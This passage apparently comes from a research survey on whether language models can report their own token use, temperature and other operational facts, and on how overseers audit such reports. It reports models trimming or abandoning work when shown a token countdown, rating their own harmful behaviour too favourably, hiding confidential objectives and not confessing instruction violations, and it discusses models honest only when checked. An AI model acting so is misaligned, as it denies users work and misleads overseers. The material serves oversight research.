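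| Model whose answers they predicted | Its own predictions | The other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% correct | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% correct | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicts its own behavior better than the other model does, so the advantage can't be due to one model being more capable. More data did not remove the advantage. In a separate test, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's behavior levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples.

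Binder and colleagues also changed the behaviour that GPT-4o had to predict by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it more practice at predicting itself. On new prompts where GPT-4o's answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. This is some evidence that the model's own state affects its predictions, but retraining alters the whole model, so the experiment can't establish which signal the predictions depended on.

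Binder and colleagues suggest that a model works out its answer internally and then reads off the property. Asked for the second letter of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount", it might arrive at "Fuji" and report "u". Another model predicting that letter would tend to arrive at its own completion instead. This would also explain why, even after training, models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. A model can't work out a whole review before producing its first word. The best early evidence of privileged access therefore comes from very short answers and doesn't extend to response length, the only operational fact among these examples.

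The ban on written reasoning matters because a model that can draft its answer first only has to read the draft, which any reader could do. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models on a text game in which the player must notice that its information may be out of date because it left the room while others stayed with the boxes. Without reasoning, no model did notably better than chance. With reasoning, several recent ones matched human players. The story contained everything they needed, so their success is evidence of careful reading rather than access to an internal state.

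*Me, Myself, and π* found that across tasks such as predicting their own words and choices, models without any fine-tuning generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The other models had no training on the target's answers, which makes them weaker competitors than those in *Looking Inward*. The study also had GPT-5.2 predict, without reasoning, which side of an ethical dilemma it would take after reasoning. These predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. This could be foresight, but the request for a prediction may instead produce a more considered answer. In a smaller model, that request spread attention more widely over the dilemma.

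All these comparisons depend on which outside model is used. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model may predict itself better than it predicts another because the two differ in training data or built-in tendencies. A fairer comparison would use a closely related model, which would share most of the first model's tendencies but not its current state.

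The outsider can be something simpler than a language model. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel re-examined an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B learned, from examples in its prompt, to predict labels computed from its own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the model's initial representations of the input words did as well or better, so the labels could be worked out from the text. In a related version, the researchers broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, and the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common label.

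### Questions about AI systems in general

Asking the same question without "you" is a control that needs no second model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) did this in *Strangers to Themselves* for nine tests of behaviour, including bias, rule-breaking and giving in to pressure. They measured how often each model behaved in a certain way under different conditions, then asked it to predict those rates. In the pressure test, for example, each condition was an exam subject, and the rate was how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The scores below are average correlations between predicted and measured rates, for twelve model versions from six labs.

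| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16, asked about AI agents in general |
| Its own results under other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28, a different model shown the same results |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28, asked about AI agents in general |

More information helped, but asking about the model itself made no clear difference: the gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. The average of other models' answers about *themselves* did better, at 0.35, probably in part because averaging cancels out random errors in individual answers. In a cleaner comparison, a single model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models.

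A result like this would mean little if all the models behaved alike, because there would be nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the measurable variation was specific to each model:

1 − (r ÷ c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share was only about 0.04 for a test of which subjects a model finds hard, but it reached about 0.97 for tests of whether agents follow a company's policies. There was plenty for the models to know about themselves in the latter, and they mostly didn't report it.

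After adjusting for how other models behaved, the predictions models made when shown the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with their own behaviour. This could reflect some self-knowledge, but careful reading of the questions could also produce it. The clearest effect of saying "you" was that models rated themselves more favourably. When shown only a description, they put their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points below those they gave for AI agents in general. Frontier models' reports about themselves were not detectably more accurate than those of smaller models, although the data can't rule out a small improvement.

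Blandfort and Pawar then fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at the kind of prediction they were trained on, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. The improvement did not transfer broadly. Training on overall rates didn't help the models predict rates for specific questions, and training on single prompts didn't help them predict general tendencies.

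The researchers' explanation also fits *Looking Inward*. The computation that produces a short answer contains the information needed to describe that answer, but no single computation contains a rate across hundreds of situations. The number of tokens a long agent task uses is more like such a rate than like the second character of an answer, because it depends on dozens of calls and tool results that don't exist yet. Researchers could easily add the same control to studies of token forecasts by also asking how many tokens a capable coding agent would use. If that forecast were just as accurate, there would be no reason to conclude that the model knows about its own token use.

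### Changing the state to see whether the report follows

Comparing accuracy can't show what produced a report. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for evidence that a report and the behaviour it describes have the same source. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional people, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would prefer. Each person had hidden weights for five features, including noise and price. The weights were random, so the model couldn't guess them from common sense, and the training data contained only the choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each feature and compared its reports with the weights implied by its choices.

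Early in training, the weights implied by the model's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden weights, but the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, so the model had learned to report its weights accurately without any practice at reporting.

Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of training layer by layer to find out what had changed inside the model. The information about preferences lay five or six layers earlier in the version that reported accurately. They suggest that it had moved to where the model's existing machinery for putting things into words could use it. A second experiment supports this, because Qwen3-14B did not learn to report accurately when they trained all 40 layers, but its reports improved markedly when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

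The researchers then trained 32 pairs of small add-ons, one of each pair for the early version and one for the late version, and scored how much each component contributed to choices and to reports. The two sets of scores had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical patterns. As a causal check, they switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Accurate reporters needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many components as inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

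This is good evidence that accurate reports can share a cause with the behaviour they describe. Researchers can't yet use it to certify an individual model, because the similarity scores of the two groups overlap. All the accurate reporters in this comparison also came from the later version, so other differences between the versions may have contributed. The study also doesn't test whether a model has an advantage over an outsider in reporting its weights. The researchers recovered the weights from the model's choices with an ordinary regression, and any outsider who saw those choices could do the same.

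In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) intervened on a model's state more directly. In 100 conversations with each of eight open models, they asked the model after every turn to rate, from 0 to 9, how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. Such ratings can't be checked against a log, so the researchers compared them with probes trained to detect each state. They read the probes across the model's previous response, before the question, and again at the start of its answer.

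The ratings depended on the activations. When the researchers pushed a model's activations along a probe's direction, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. The average shift across models ranged from 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the state. In the two models where they also pushed the activations by the same amount in random directions, four of the eight probe directions had a larger effect than any random one.

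But the ratings were poor measurements of the state before the question. Where rating and probe were clearly related, the probe reading from before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings, and the reading from after it explained 13.6%. The question moved the activations by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a neutral question about the length of the last response moved them just as far. Part of the stronger link after the question may be circular, since by then the model is already computing its rating.

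The ratings were also unspecific. A rating was most closely related to the probe for the same state in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In one model, the happiness rating followed the probe for interest far more closely than the probe for happiness.

Even if a question disturbs the model's internal signal, researchers can still score a reply about operational facts against the record. For example, asking about the length of the last answer doesn't change how long it was. But because of the disturbance, a model could have good information about its output while it writes and still have trouble using it when a user asks.

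A model's report can change after an intervention without describing the state that was altered. In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, Claude models could sometimes tell when researchers had injected a concept into their activations. Singh and colleagues reproduced the effect in open models and added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injections, and they still couldn't tell the two apart when given a separate option for manipulation through text. They may have been detecting that something was odd rather than that someone had altered their activations. A model whose length forecast changes after an intervention could likewise be reacting to a general disturbance, so the test of length forecasts proposed earlier includes random alterations.

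### Temperature, model name and training cut-off

Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. If the model gives each possible token a score z, the probability of choosing token i at temperature T is

p_i = exp(z_i ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(z_j ÷ T).

A token that scores one point higher than another is 7.4 times as likely to be chosen at a temperature of 0.5, but only about twice as likely at 1.5. Temperature is hard for a model to report. The user or developer can set it for each request, so the model can't have learned the current value in training. It also takes effect only after the model has computed its scores, so the only evidence of it is in the words that come out.

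Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini models about their own sampling temperature. When told to estimate its temperature, Gemini Pro 1.0 usually denied having one. They then had it write a short sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, called this simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH".

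Comșa and Shanahan call this a minimal form of introspection because an accurate report is causally linked to the model's temperature, which affected the sentence, which in turn affected the judgement. They contrast it with Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem, which included reading the poem aloud several times. That account imitates what human poets say and has no such link to how the model works. They use the elephant sentences as illustrations and don't measure how often the judgement is right.

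Song and colleagues reply that this is like taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly say whether they have a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer. To find out what the models based their reports on, they asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two newer Gemini models for "factual" or "crazy" sentences at sampling temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a low temperature after a factual sentence and a high one after a crazy sentence, whatever the actual setting. They also compared each model's judgement of its own temperature with other models' judgements of the same sentences, and found that the models were no more accurate about themselves.

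The first result is better evidence about privileged access. In the second test, no participant did better than chance, so the test can't show whether one knew more than another. Its result still counts against the accuracy of the models' reports.

A model could in principle judge its own temperature better than an outsider could. At a temperature near zero, every word is the one the model rated most likely, while at a high temperature many are words it rated unlikely. A model that could compare the text with its own predictions would have evidence that a different model could only approximate. To test this, researchers would need longer passages, because one sentence contains few word choices, and would have to keep the style the same at every temperature.

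A model can learn even less about its name from introspection. Binder and colleagues use "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" as an example of a true statement that is unlikely to be introspective, because the name probably appears in the fine-tuning data or the prompt. People choose the name, and the same weights would compute the same answers under a different one. If a developer puts a false name in the prompt and the model repeats it, the answer comes from the prompt.

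The same is true of the training cut-off, the date a model's training data ends. A model may have learned the date in later training, or the prompt may state it. Without either, it could guess from the latest events it knows about. That guess would probably be too early, because people keep writing about events for years, so the training data has little about the last few months before the cut-off. A user could make the same estimate by asking the model about the news.

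## Showing agents a running count of what they have used

A harness already has a record of the model's token use and can copy the figure into the next prompt, so the model doesn't need to track it. The counting tags that helped small models write to a requested length worked this way, as did the VISTA dashboard.

A running count helps an agent stay within a budget only if the agent sees an up-to-date count, reads it correctly and acts on it. If an agent with 8,000 tokens left opens a 20,000-token file, the harness may have shown an outdated count, the agent may have misread the count, or the agent may have read it correctly and opened the file anyway. The dashboard results suggest that models rarely misread a displayed total. Acting on the total is harder, and models that were shown timestamps also made poor use of them.

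### What providers insert

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 receive a running count, which Anthropic calls "context awareness". Anthropic originally said it had trained Claude to use this count and to keep working until the very end of a task instead of guessing how much room was left. In practice, Sonnet 4.5 became known for wrapping up early. Anthropic has since deprecated that model and now points developers to a different feature for giving other models an explicit budget.

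Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes this feature, which the company introduced in 2026 and is in beta on models including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The developer sets a budget of at least 20,000 tokens for the whole task, and Claude sees a countdown that covers its reasoning, tool calls, tool results and output. The budget is advisory, and Claude may exceed it to finish an action that would be disruptive to interrupt. A separate setting enforces a limit on each request's output.

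In goal mode, OpenAI's Codex keeps working until it either judges that it has reached the goal or runs out of tokens (Willison, *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, 2026). *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) lists the figures the model sees as it works, including elapsed time, the only one it could never work out from the text. *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a budget that several agents share and that the harness enforces. *Codex CLI v0.153.0* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an experimental mode, off by default, that adds the remaining capacity to every call.

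| Feature | What the model sees | At the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude context awareness | Window size, then tokens used and remaining after each tool call | Generation stops when the window is full |
| Claude task budget | A countdown throughout the task | Nothing stops the agent |
| Codex goal mode | Elapsed time, tokens used, total budget, tokens remaining | The harness tells the agent to wrap up |
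| Codex shared budget | Tokens remaining, at set points | Responses in progress finish, then the harness aborts further turns |

### What the count leaves out

A correct count can still mislead an agent about its total token use. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens that makes three calls. In the first it generates 5,000 tokens. In the second it reads a 2,800-token tool result and generates 4,000 tokens, and in the third it reads 1,200 and writes a 6,000-token report. The countdown falls by 19,000 because it counts each piece of text once. But the agent also re-reads the earlier text in each later call, so its total token use is nearly 36,000.

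The gap grows with the number of calls. In the earlier 40-call example, an agent that told a user the countdown's figure was its total token use would understate the total by a factor of about 25. The shared budget in Codex can track cost more closely, because developers can weight input and output tokens differently. In Vaughan's example settings, an input token counts for a tenth of an output token.

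Developers can also introduce errors. If their software both resends the full conversation and subtracts past use from the budget, the countdown drops too fast and Claude stops early. The agent would then be accurately repeating a wrong number. The error is hard to spot because only the model sees the countdown, and the usage record Anthropic returns to the harness doesn't include it.

### Does a count improve the work?

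*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on agents that answered difficult questions by searching the web and opening pages. Each agent could use each tool up to 100 times, and the harness ended the run if either allowance ran out. In one condition, the harness inserted a *Budget Tracker* after every tool result. The tracker listed the calls used and remaining for each tool and included an instruction to make the best use of them. The agent also received advice at the start on how to use its tools at different budget levels.

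Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Some of these gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, but nine increases out of nine would rarely happen by chance. The next table shows how Gemini 2.5 Pro did on BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts.

| Tracker | Calls allowed per tool | Accuracy | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
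|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
| No | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ |
| No | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |
| Yes | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the agent with the tracker matched the accuracy of the 100-call agent with a tenth of the budget and at 31% lower cost. But the 100-call agent made only 14 searches on average, so the tenfold difference in budget overstates the difference in searches. With the limit held at ten, adding the tracker raised the cost by 31%, and the agent searched a little more and opened nearly twice as many pages. The tracker therefore helped the agent use its allowance well but did not reduce how much of it the agent used.

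A running count may help an agent answer before it runs out of calls when the limit is low, such as ten, and keep it from stopping too early when the limit is high. Liu and colleagues found that agents with a limit of 100 calls and no tracker often stopped with most of their calls left, because they judged their answer good enough or thought they were stuck. The tracker gives advice as well as the count, so these comparisons can't show how much the count itself contributed.

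### A stated figure and a calculated one

A prompt can contain everything an agent needs to work out its remaining budget without stating the result. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, compared the two. They gave models 500 questions one at a time, with an imaginary budget of $10,000 for web searches. One version of the prompt stated how many searches were left. The other gave the price of a search, the total budget and the number of searches so far, so the model had to calculate

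searches left = (10,000 − price × searches made) ÷ price,

rounded down. At $50 a search, for example, a model that has made 80 searches has 120 left. The researchers varied the price and let the models overspend.

With the stated figure, most models searched less as the price rose, but they still regularly exceeded the budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to the budget, while Gemma3-27B often overspent even when a search cost more than $50. With the calculated figure, no model kept its searches under control.

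The arithmetic is simple, so the models probably either skipped it or ignored the result. Asking them how many searches they had left would have shown which, but Wu and colleagues didn't do this. Either way, a developer should put the quantity that the decision depends on into the prompt so that the agent doesn't have to derive it.

Even an agent that knows it has 120 searches left must decide which questions to use them on, and the models were poor at this too. Wu and colleagues trained a small predictor on each open model's activations to estimate which questions the model couldn't answer well alone. When they allowed searches for 40% of the questions, choosing those questions with the predictor worked at least as well as letting the model choose, for all six open models. But the predictor had an advantage because it could rank all 500 questions before using any searches, while the models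 had to decide on each question as it came, and any searches beyond the limit didn't count.

### Training agents to keep to a budget

Training is an obvious remedy for agents that see the count but don't act on it. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to complete everyday digital tasks by writing code. Each agent had a budget of tokens, steps or calls to apps, and the harness showed it how much remained after every step. Even with this count, the larger model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs before training.

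The researchers compared ten rewards that took the budget into account. In the three below, R is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it fails, C is the amount the run used, and B is the budget.

- *Gate* pays R if C ≤ B and 0 otherwise.
- *Gate-Neg* pays R if C ≤ B and −1 otherwise.
- *Dual* pays R minus two penalties for overspending. One is ½ × (C ÷ B − 1), up to a maximum of ½. The other is a fixed charge, also at most ½, which rises during training if the agent exceeds that budget in more than 5% of runs.

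These rewards treat the same run very differently, as the table shows for Dual at its highest fixed charge.

| Run | Gate | Gate-Neg | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success within budget | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Failure within budget | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Success, 50% over budget | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Failure, 50% over budget | 0 | −1 | −0.75 |

Under Gate-Neg, an agent does better by failing within budget than by succeeding slightly late. Gate-Neg generally produced the best compliance, but its rate of success within budget averaged 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget. The average gap was 2.9 points for Dual and 3.3 for the much simpler Gate.

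The stronger rewards improved both success and compliance over training on task success alone, including at budgets the agents hadn't seen in training. With only ten steps, agents trained on Gate or Dual also made more app calls per step, about 1.9 compared with about one for the agent trained on success alone. No reward produced perfect compliance, and Lamb and colleagues say that a strict budget still needs a cutoff. Most of the comparisons rest on a single training run per method, so the exact ranking of the rewards is uncertain.

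With token budgets, the agent also had to begin each step by forecasting how many tokens the step would use, including its reasoning, and then keep to that number. The harness then reported the actual count. An agent could make its forecasts more accurate by learning to predict its output or by adjusting its output to match the forecast. The rewards did not depend on the forecasts. The study mainly measures success and compliance, so the improvement doesn't show whether the forecasts became more accurate.

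### What a meter can't supply

A good meter largely removes the need for self-knowledge about past use, since the harness is a better source for a run's token count than the model's introspection. But an agent deciding whether to continue has to compare its remaining budget with what the rest of the job will need, and the meter shows only the remaining budget.

A running count is more useful when an agent can shorten its work to fit the budget. An agent writing a summary or surveying the web can use the count to decide when to finish. But a software repair may need another 40,000 tokens, and an agent with 30,000 left will fail however carefully it tracks the count. In *BAGEN*, agents were told at every turn how much they had used, yet the ranges they gave for the remaining amount contained the true value at most half the time.

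An agent could use the meter to predict how many more tokens it needs if it could estimate its progress accurately. Suppose it has used 60,000 tokens and is 60% done. If token use rises in proportion to progress, it needs another 40,000. But the simulated household agents described earlier overestimated their progress late in a run. If this agent estimated that it was 75% done, it would predict needing only 20,000 more, half the true amount, even with an exact meter.

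A running count starts at zero, so it gives an agent no information about the task before work begins. Anthropic advises developers to run a sample of tasks without a budget first, then start with a budget that would have been enough for 99% of them. The forecast is then based on past runs, as in *TokenCast*. An agent could infer from such a budget how long these tasks usually take, so researchers testing an agent's own forecasts should keep the budget out of the prompt.

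### When the count changes the work

A visible limit can also make an agent behave worse. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that in very long sessions the model occasionally trims its work, offers to summarise and hand over, or suggests starting a new session. This happens most often when the harness shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic recommends hiding such counts where possible and otherwise telling the model that it has "ample context remaining". That fixed reassurance will become false if the context fills up. Like the reports of context anxiety in Sonnet 4.5, this is a developer's observation with no published rates.

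This advice is at odds with task budgets, which show the same model a countdown because the developer wants it to finish sooner. When a context window fills up, the harness can often summarise the conversation and let the agent carry on, so stopping early gains nothing. Anthropic warns that a task budget far too small for the job, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, may lead Claude to refuse the task, reduce its scope or stop with a partial result. Refusing may be right if the budget is a real limit, but if the developer chose the number carelessly, the agent has given up on work it could have done.

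To test whether a running count distorts agents' behavior or just helps them use resources sensibly, researchers could give agents the same task and the same amount of resources, and show them no count, the true count or an inflated one. If agents with plenty of resources left did less work when they saw the true count than when they saw none, the display itself would be causing the distortion.

A harness can also show the count less often. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* (2026) recommends a reminder when 65,536 tokens remain and another each time that number halves, down to 512. This avoids a constant countdown, but just before a new reminder the agent may have only half the tokens that the last one showed.

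## How an overseer can check a model's reports

An overseer is anyone responsible for what a model does, from a developer reviewing one repair to a company running thousands of agents. To check a report, an overseer needs something to compare it with, and what they can use depends on the quantity the model is reporting.

| Quantity | What settles it | Who has it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
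| Tokens and cost | Usage record | The provider, which sends the harness a copy | Outsiders can't count hidden reasoning |
| Time | A clock | Anyone who times the request | Network delay |
| Actions | Transcript | Whoever runs the harness | A user may see only the final report |
| Confidence | Outcomes of many tasks | Whoever keeps track of them | One outcome proves little |
| Depth of reasoning | No agreed measure | Only someone with the activations could compute one | No standard to compare a report with |

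An overseer can detect a wrong token count or a false claim about work from a single case. OverclaimBench and *FaithDetector* used transcripts to detect false claims about work. An overseer currently has no way to check a claim like "I thought deeply about this." The deep-thinking ratio is a candidate measure, but its inventors validated it only against accuracy.

### Who holds the record

The user often has the least information. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the harness makes the calls, a broker chooses a provider for each one, and the provider runs the model and reports the tokens. The user receives an answer and a total. The harness could add calls that the user never authorised, the broker could charge twice for one call or quietly switch to a cheaper model, and the provider could inflate the token count.

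Reasoning tokens are particularly hard to check. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both give developers a separate count of them, but OpenAI doesn't show the tokens themselves. Anthropic warns that the billed count won't match the visible text when users pay for the full reasoning but see only a summary. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), an OpenAI model given 22 human rights cases used an average of 1,700 to 3,500 reasoning tokens per case, depending on the prompt, but with one prompt half of the reasoning summaries were empty.

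Records can also be wrong without any dishonesty. *Token Budgets* (2026) notes that when a user cancels a response midway, the final usage figures may never reach the harness, which then counts too few tokens. Software on the user's side also can't correct a wrong figure from the provider. If a model estimates that it used 2,000 reasoning tokens and the record shows 2,600, the record is normally much better evidence, but an overseer may still want to know whether to trust it.

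### Auditing billed reasoning

Several research groups have tried to check the provider's count of reasoning tokens from outside. That count is the standard for scoring a model's self-reports about reasoning tokens, but these groups don't test self-reports, because they don't ask the model how long it reasoned.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, built a system called PALACE that estimates the hidden count from the question and the final answer. A small router first identifies the subject and selects a version of the auditing model trained on it. This model receives the question, the answer and their lengths, reasons about how much work the problem needed, and gives a number. If the provider's count differs by more than a set tolerance, PALACE flags the answer. During training, the auditing model earned the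 reward

max(0, 1 − relative error),

so it earned nothing for an estimate more than twice the true count.

The next table compares PALACE, using Qwen2.5-3B, with a simple network whose only inputs are the lengths of the question and answer. The last two columns give the error in the total across all questions.

| Subject | Within 33%: lengths only | Within 33%: PALACE | Average error: lengths only | Average error: PALACE | Error in total: lengths only | Error in total: PALACE |
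|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 68% | 87% | 26% | 18% | 1% | 6% |
| Maths | 27% | 62% | 87% | 31% | 2% | 7% |
| Coding | 45% | 60% | 87% | 35% | 1% | 6% |
| Medicine | 45% | 59% | 79% | 34% | 1% | 14% |

PALACE is much more accurate on single answers, but still too imprecise to catch a provider that adds 20% to each count. Some of this error is unavoidable because of the variation between runs described earlier. For a large bill, the error in the total matters more, and the simple network's totals were closer in every subject. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the network memorising the typical lengths in each dataset. It would probably do worse for a customer whose questions differed from those in training.

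PALACE also needs the company under audit to release examples of its model's reasoning for training. Its tests used open reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from it, so its accuracy on a closed model's real bills is unknown.

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) argues that an audit should verify the count of hidden tokens and also establish that they contributed to the answer, since a provider could pad the reasoning itself. *CoIn* (2025) attempts both checks. It has the provider store fingerprints of the reasoning in a hash tree, a structure that makes later changes detectable, and tests whether the content is relevant. It detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez instead query a provider repeatedly until they have statistical evidence of misreporting. But according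 to *Token Inflation* (2026), all three methods can miss inflation when the provider controls the evidence.

Stronger audits require proof from the provider. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, have an auditor send ordinary-looking requests and then demand cryptographic proof that the provider processed them as it said. Proofs are expensive, but only a few requests need them. If a provider cheats on a share α of requests and an audit exposes a cheated request with probability d, the number of audits needed to keep the chance of missing the fraud down to η is

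N = ln η ÷ ln(1 − αd).

If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and auditing a request exposes cheating only 1% of the time it occurs, an overseer needs about 3,000 audits to have a 95% chance of catching the fraud. A large service could easily handle that many. This assumes that the provider can't tell an audit from a normal request, because otherwise it could behave honestly only when audited.

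Du and colleagues propose a system in which each party signs a record as a call passes through it. An auditor then matches the calls the provider accepted with the receipts on the bill, one to one. The system added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request while the service was running. In one test, the auditor rejected all 1,600 forged or altered submissions, but it accepted all 500 submissions in which the harness, broker and provider colluded to produce a consistent false record.

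### From checkable answers to uncheckable ones

Some questions about a model, such as whether it has desires or feels pain, have no record to check its answers against. For these, Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, propose training a model on questions with known answers, such as "Would you be able to perform this task?" and "What would your response to this question be?", then testing it on kinds of question left out of training. If it did well on those, its answers about desires would deserve more weight. Perez and Long say they are not confident that this will work.

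The argument depends on four premises:

- There are enough questions about a model with known answers.
- A model that learns to answer them does so by drawing on its internal states.
- This ability carries over to other kinds of question.
- The model answers uncheckable questions as honestly as checkable ones.

Operational facts largely satisfy the first premise, since a harness can produce and score thousands of questions about them with little effort. But many of these questions would be poor training material, because a model can answer those about token counts by reading a counter and has no internal record of elapsed time. Questions about the model's confidence or the next word of its answer are more promising.

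To test the second premise, Perez and Long propose a control. One model would learn to answer questions like "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?" and another would learn to answer the same kind of question without "your". Researchers would then compare how likely each is to say that it has desires. A difference would suggest that training a model on questions about itself had changed its answer, though it wouldn't show that the new answer was correct. The model could also have found a shortcut, as Llama-3.2-1B did in the neuron experiment. Atkinson and colleagues' similarity score could help because researchers can compute it without knowing the right answer, but it would first have to separate accurate from inaccurate reporters more cleanly.

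The third premise has mixed support. Training models to predict their own behaviour has transferred poorly to other kinds of self-prediction, but training them to be honest has transferred surprisingly far. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer to a school-level question and admitted it when asked. In the others, it answered correctly and confirmed that. The researchers then gave it longer tasks with a second objective, such as booking only one airline's flights, and told it to keep that objective confidential. When questioned, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having one. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it and rarely confessed to an objective it didn't have. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real objectives it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true,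 was 0.98.

The secret objective was in the prompt, so the model only had to repeat it. Another experiment supports this. When the fine-tuned model answered questions about transcripts produced by the original GPT-4.1, it detected secret objectives almost as well, although it recovered fewer details. The training evidently made the model more likely to disclose information but didn't give it new information about itself. It may also have made the model less likely to follow instructions in general. When a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions, the model followed the developer 61% of the time, down from 72%.

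Li and colleagues also separated honesty from accuracy, using hard questions that GPT-4.1 answered wrongly ten times out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer. Training the model to correctly call those answers false mostly eliminated the transfer to secret objectives. Training it to call them true, as it apparently believed, restored much of the transfer. So scoring a model against a record could backfire if the model can't know the recorded fact. For instance, rewarding it for reporting the right number of seconds might teach it to say whatever the grader wants. Li and colleagues didn't test such questions, but their result is a reason to start with facts the model can know.

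The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. Developers have little reason to train a particular answer to "How many files did you read?", but they shape what models say about feelings. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) gave a 48-item questionnaire to 206 open models, including 67 pairs from before and after the later stages of training. It concludes that this training encourages models to say they have some kinds of inner life, such as warmth, and discourages them from claiming other kinds that they still readily attribute to someone else. Perez and Long foresaw this problem and recommended discarding statements about inner life during training, so that the model is neither rewarded nor penalised for them.

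A model might also learn which answers people can check. Its accurate reports about token counts would then be no evidence that it is honest about its goals, because a model that was honest only when someone could check would give the same reports. Guo and colleagues can disguise their audits as ordinary requests, but a model can recognise that nobody can check its answer to a question about pain. Researchers could partly get around this by asking questions that only seem uncheckable. For example, they could remove from an agent's context the part of the transcript where it read a file, keep a private copy, and ask the agent what it had read. If the agent answered less honestly when it had no reason to expect a check, its accuracy on checkable questions would not be evidence that it is honest on the rest.

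### Training a model to confess

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an attempt to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to be honest even when it has done something wrong. After answering a user, the model receives a further message requesting a separate report, which OpenAI calls a confession. The model has to list every instruction it should have followed, say whether it followed each one, and note any uncertainties. A second reward model scores only the confession, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated can keep the reward for cheating and receive another for admitting it.

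In tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI defines this as a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in half of them, it would have failed to confess nearly 9% of its violations. OpenAI says most of these failures came from confusion, such as the model not realising it had made a mistake.

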